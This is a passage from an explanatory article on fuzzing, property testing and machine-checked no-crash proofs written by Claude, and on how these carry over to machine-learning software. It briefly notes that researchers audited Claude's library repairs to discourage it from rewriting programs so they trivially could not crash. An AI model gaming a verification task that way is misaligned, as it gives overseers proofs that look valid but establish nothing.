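2. Software combines this program with a formal description of the processor and of Linux, and generates a theorem from them. The theorem states that the program ends normally for every input smaller than 64 MB.
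3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, a language for formal proofs, and Rocq's checker verifies it.
4. If Claude comes across a real bug, it repairs the library and proves the theorem for the repaired program. The researchers penalised repairs and audited them, to discourage Claude from rewriting a program so that it trivially could not crash.

The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so random testing can cover only a negligible share of them. The proof rules out every crash that its theorem covers. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which needed an input of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try.

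*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes machine-checked proofs totalling 180 million lines. Nobody has to read them, because the checker is independent of the model that wrote them. People do have to check the theorem, the harness, and the descriptions of the processor and Linux, and they have to trust the checker. For comparison, proving the correctness of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took experts about 20 person-years. Anthropic is also publishing the theorems that Claude could not prove.

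Lim and colleagues object that a fuzz-test harness is a poor theorem to prove. They illustrate this with a small library, written for the purpose, that has functions to open a block of data, read part of it and close it. If a caller asks for more data than the block holds, the read function should shorten the request to the amount that remains, but a bug makes it shorten the request to the size of the whole block.

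Suppose the block holds 64 bytes and a program reads 40 of them, then requests another 40. Only 24 remain, but 40 is less than 64, so the function doesn't shorten the request and reads 16 bytes past the end of the block. The usual fuzz test opens the block, reads once and closes it. The mistake has no effect on the first read because the amount remaining equals the size of the block. A proof that this test never crashes would therefore be correct even though the function still has the bug.

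They propose harnesses that convert the input bytes into any permitted sequence of calls, so that a proof would cover every program that uses the library correctly. The harness must exclude forbidden sequences, such as reading from a closed block, because the resulting crashes would be the caller's fault. Lim and colleagues have built such harnesses for 29 libraries and published them as challenges. Proving them is harder because the proof must cover call sequences of any length. The same harnesses would also improve ordinary fuzzing, which also cannot find a bug that its harness never triggers.

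Random tests can also find faults in code that a proof assumes is correct. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, that had been proved correct in the language Lean. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. The proof covered only the compression program, but fuzzing also tested the runtime because it ran the two together.

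### What carries over to machine learning software

V8, Rust's `regex` and the libraries in the no-crash proofs are ordinary software, so the figures from these studies do not apply directly to machine learning systems. The finding most likely to carry over is that fuzzing and AI code analysis find partly different bugs, because the processor code in PyTorch and TensorFlow is mostly C++, like V8, and has similar memory errors. The amount of overlap could be quite different, since V8 has been fuzzed much more than most library functions.

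Property-based tests carry over to machine learning most easily, since they have already found bugs in NumPy. The agent built by Maaz and colleagues also found a bug in Hugging Face's `tokenizers`, a library that splits text into tokens for language models, though the bug was only a missing bracket in code that colours a display.

The no-crash proofs could in principle be extended to machine learning libraries. FlashFuzz has produced harnesses for 1,813 functions, and the same process could turn a harness into a theorem. But those harnesses keep every tensor dimension below 16, so the proofs would not cover tensors with larger dimensions. The formal description of the machine also covers only sequential programs on a CPU. It excludes GPUs, where GPU-Fuzz found its memory errors, and servers that handle many requests at once, where GRIEF found corrupted data and crashes.

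With trained models, the main obstacle is stating what to prove, because nobody has a formal definition of a handwritten 7 or of a sensible reply to a confused message. A classifier that provably never crashes may still confidently label static as a 7. Researchers can prove for some networks that no change below a certain size alters the label of a particular image, but such a proof doesn't cover images that look different from that one.

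Numerical code is more promising because its correct behaviour is often easy to define. Theorem has developed a method that combines random property tests with partial evaluation, which computes in advance the parts of a program that do not depend on unknown inputs. The company says that the work needed to find a bug then grows with the logarithm of the bug's rarity. If so, each doubling in rarity would add a fixed amount of work, and a bug a million times rarer would add only about 20 times that amount, instead of requiring a million times as many tests.

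Theorem demonstrated the method on the faulty token search that had degraded Claude's answers in 2025. It generated the tests from a general description of what the search should do, without using Anthropic's example of the failure. The token search is a more relevant target than a browser, but Theorem developed the method and already knew where the bug was. A fairer test would apply the method to many numerical functions with undisclosed faults and compare it with plain random testing given the same computing time.

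The table compares the methods when they work as intended.

| Method | What it can establish | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tests from one distribution | An upper limit on the failure rate for that distribution | An oracle and many cheap runs | Most failures much rarer than one in the number of tests |
| Coverage-guided fuzzing | That particular faults exist | Feedback that changes on the way to a fault | Faults that its harness or oracle does not cover |
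| Gradient search | That a failure exists close to a given input | The model's weights and a score that changes gradually | Sudden failures, and errors under other kinds of change |
| Failure predictor with importance sampling | Particular failures and an unbiased failure rate | Records of weaker versions that fail in related ways | New kinds of failure, in most runs |
| Code analysis by a language model | That particular faults exist, including logic bugs | Source code and a way to confirm each report | An unknown share of bugs, and faults in a model's learned behaviour |
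| Formal proof | That no input covered by the theorem breaks the stated rule | A precise rule and an accurate description of the machine | Anything outside the theorem or that description |
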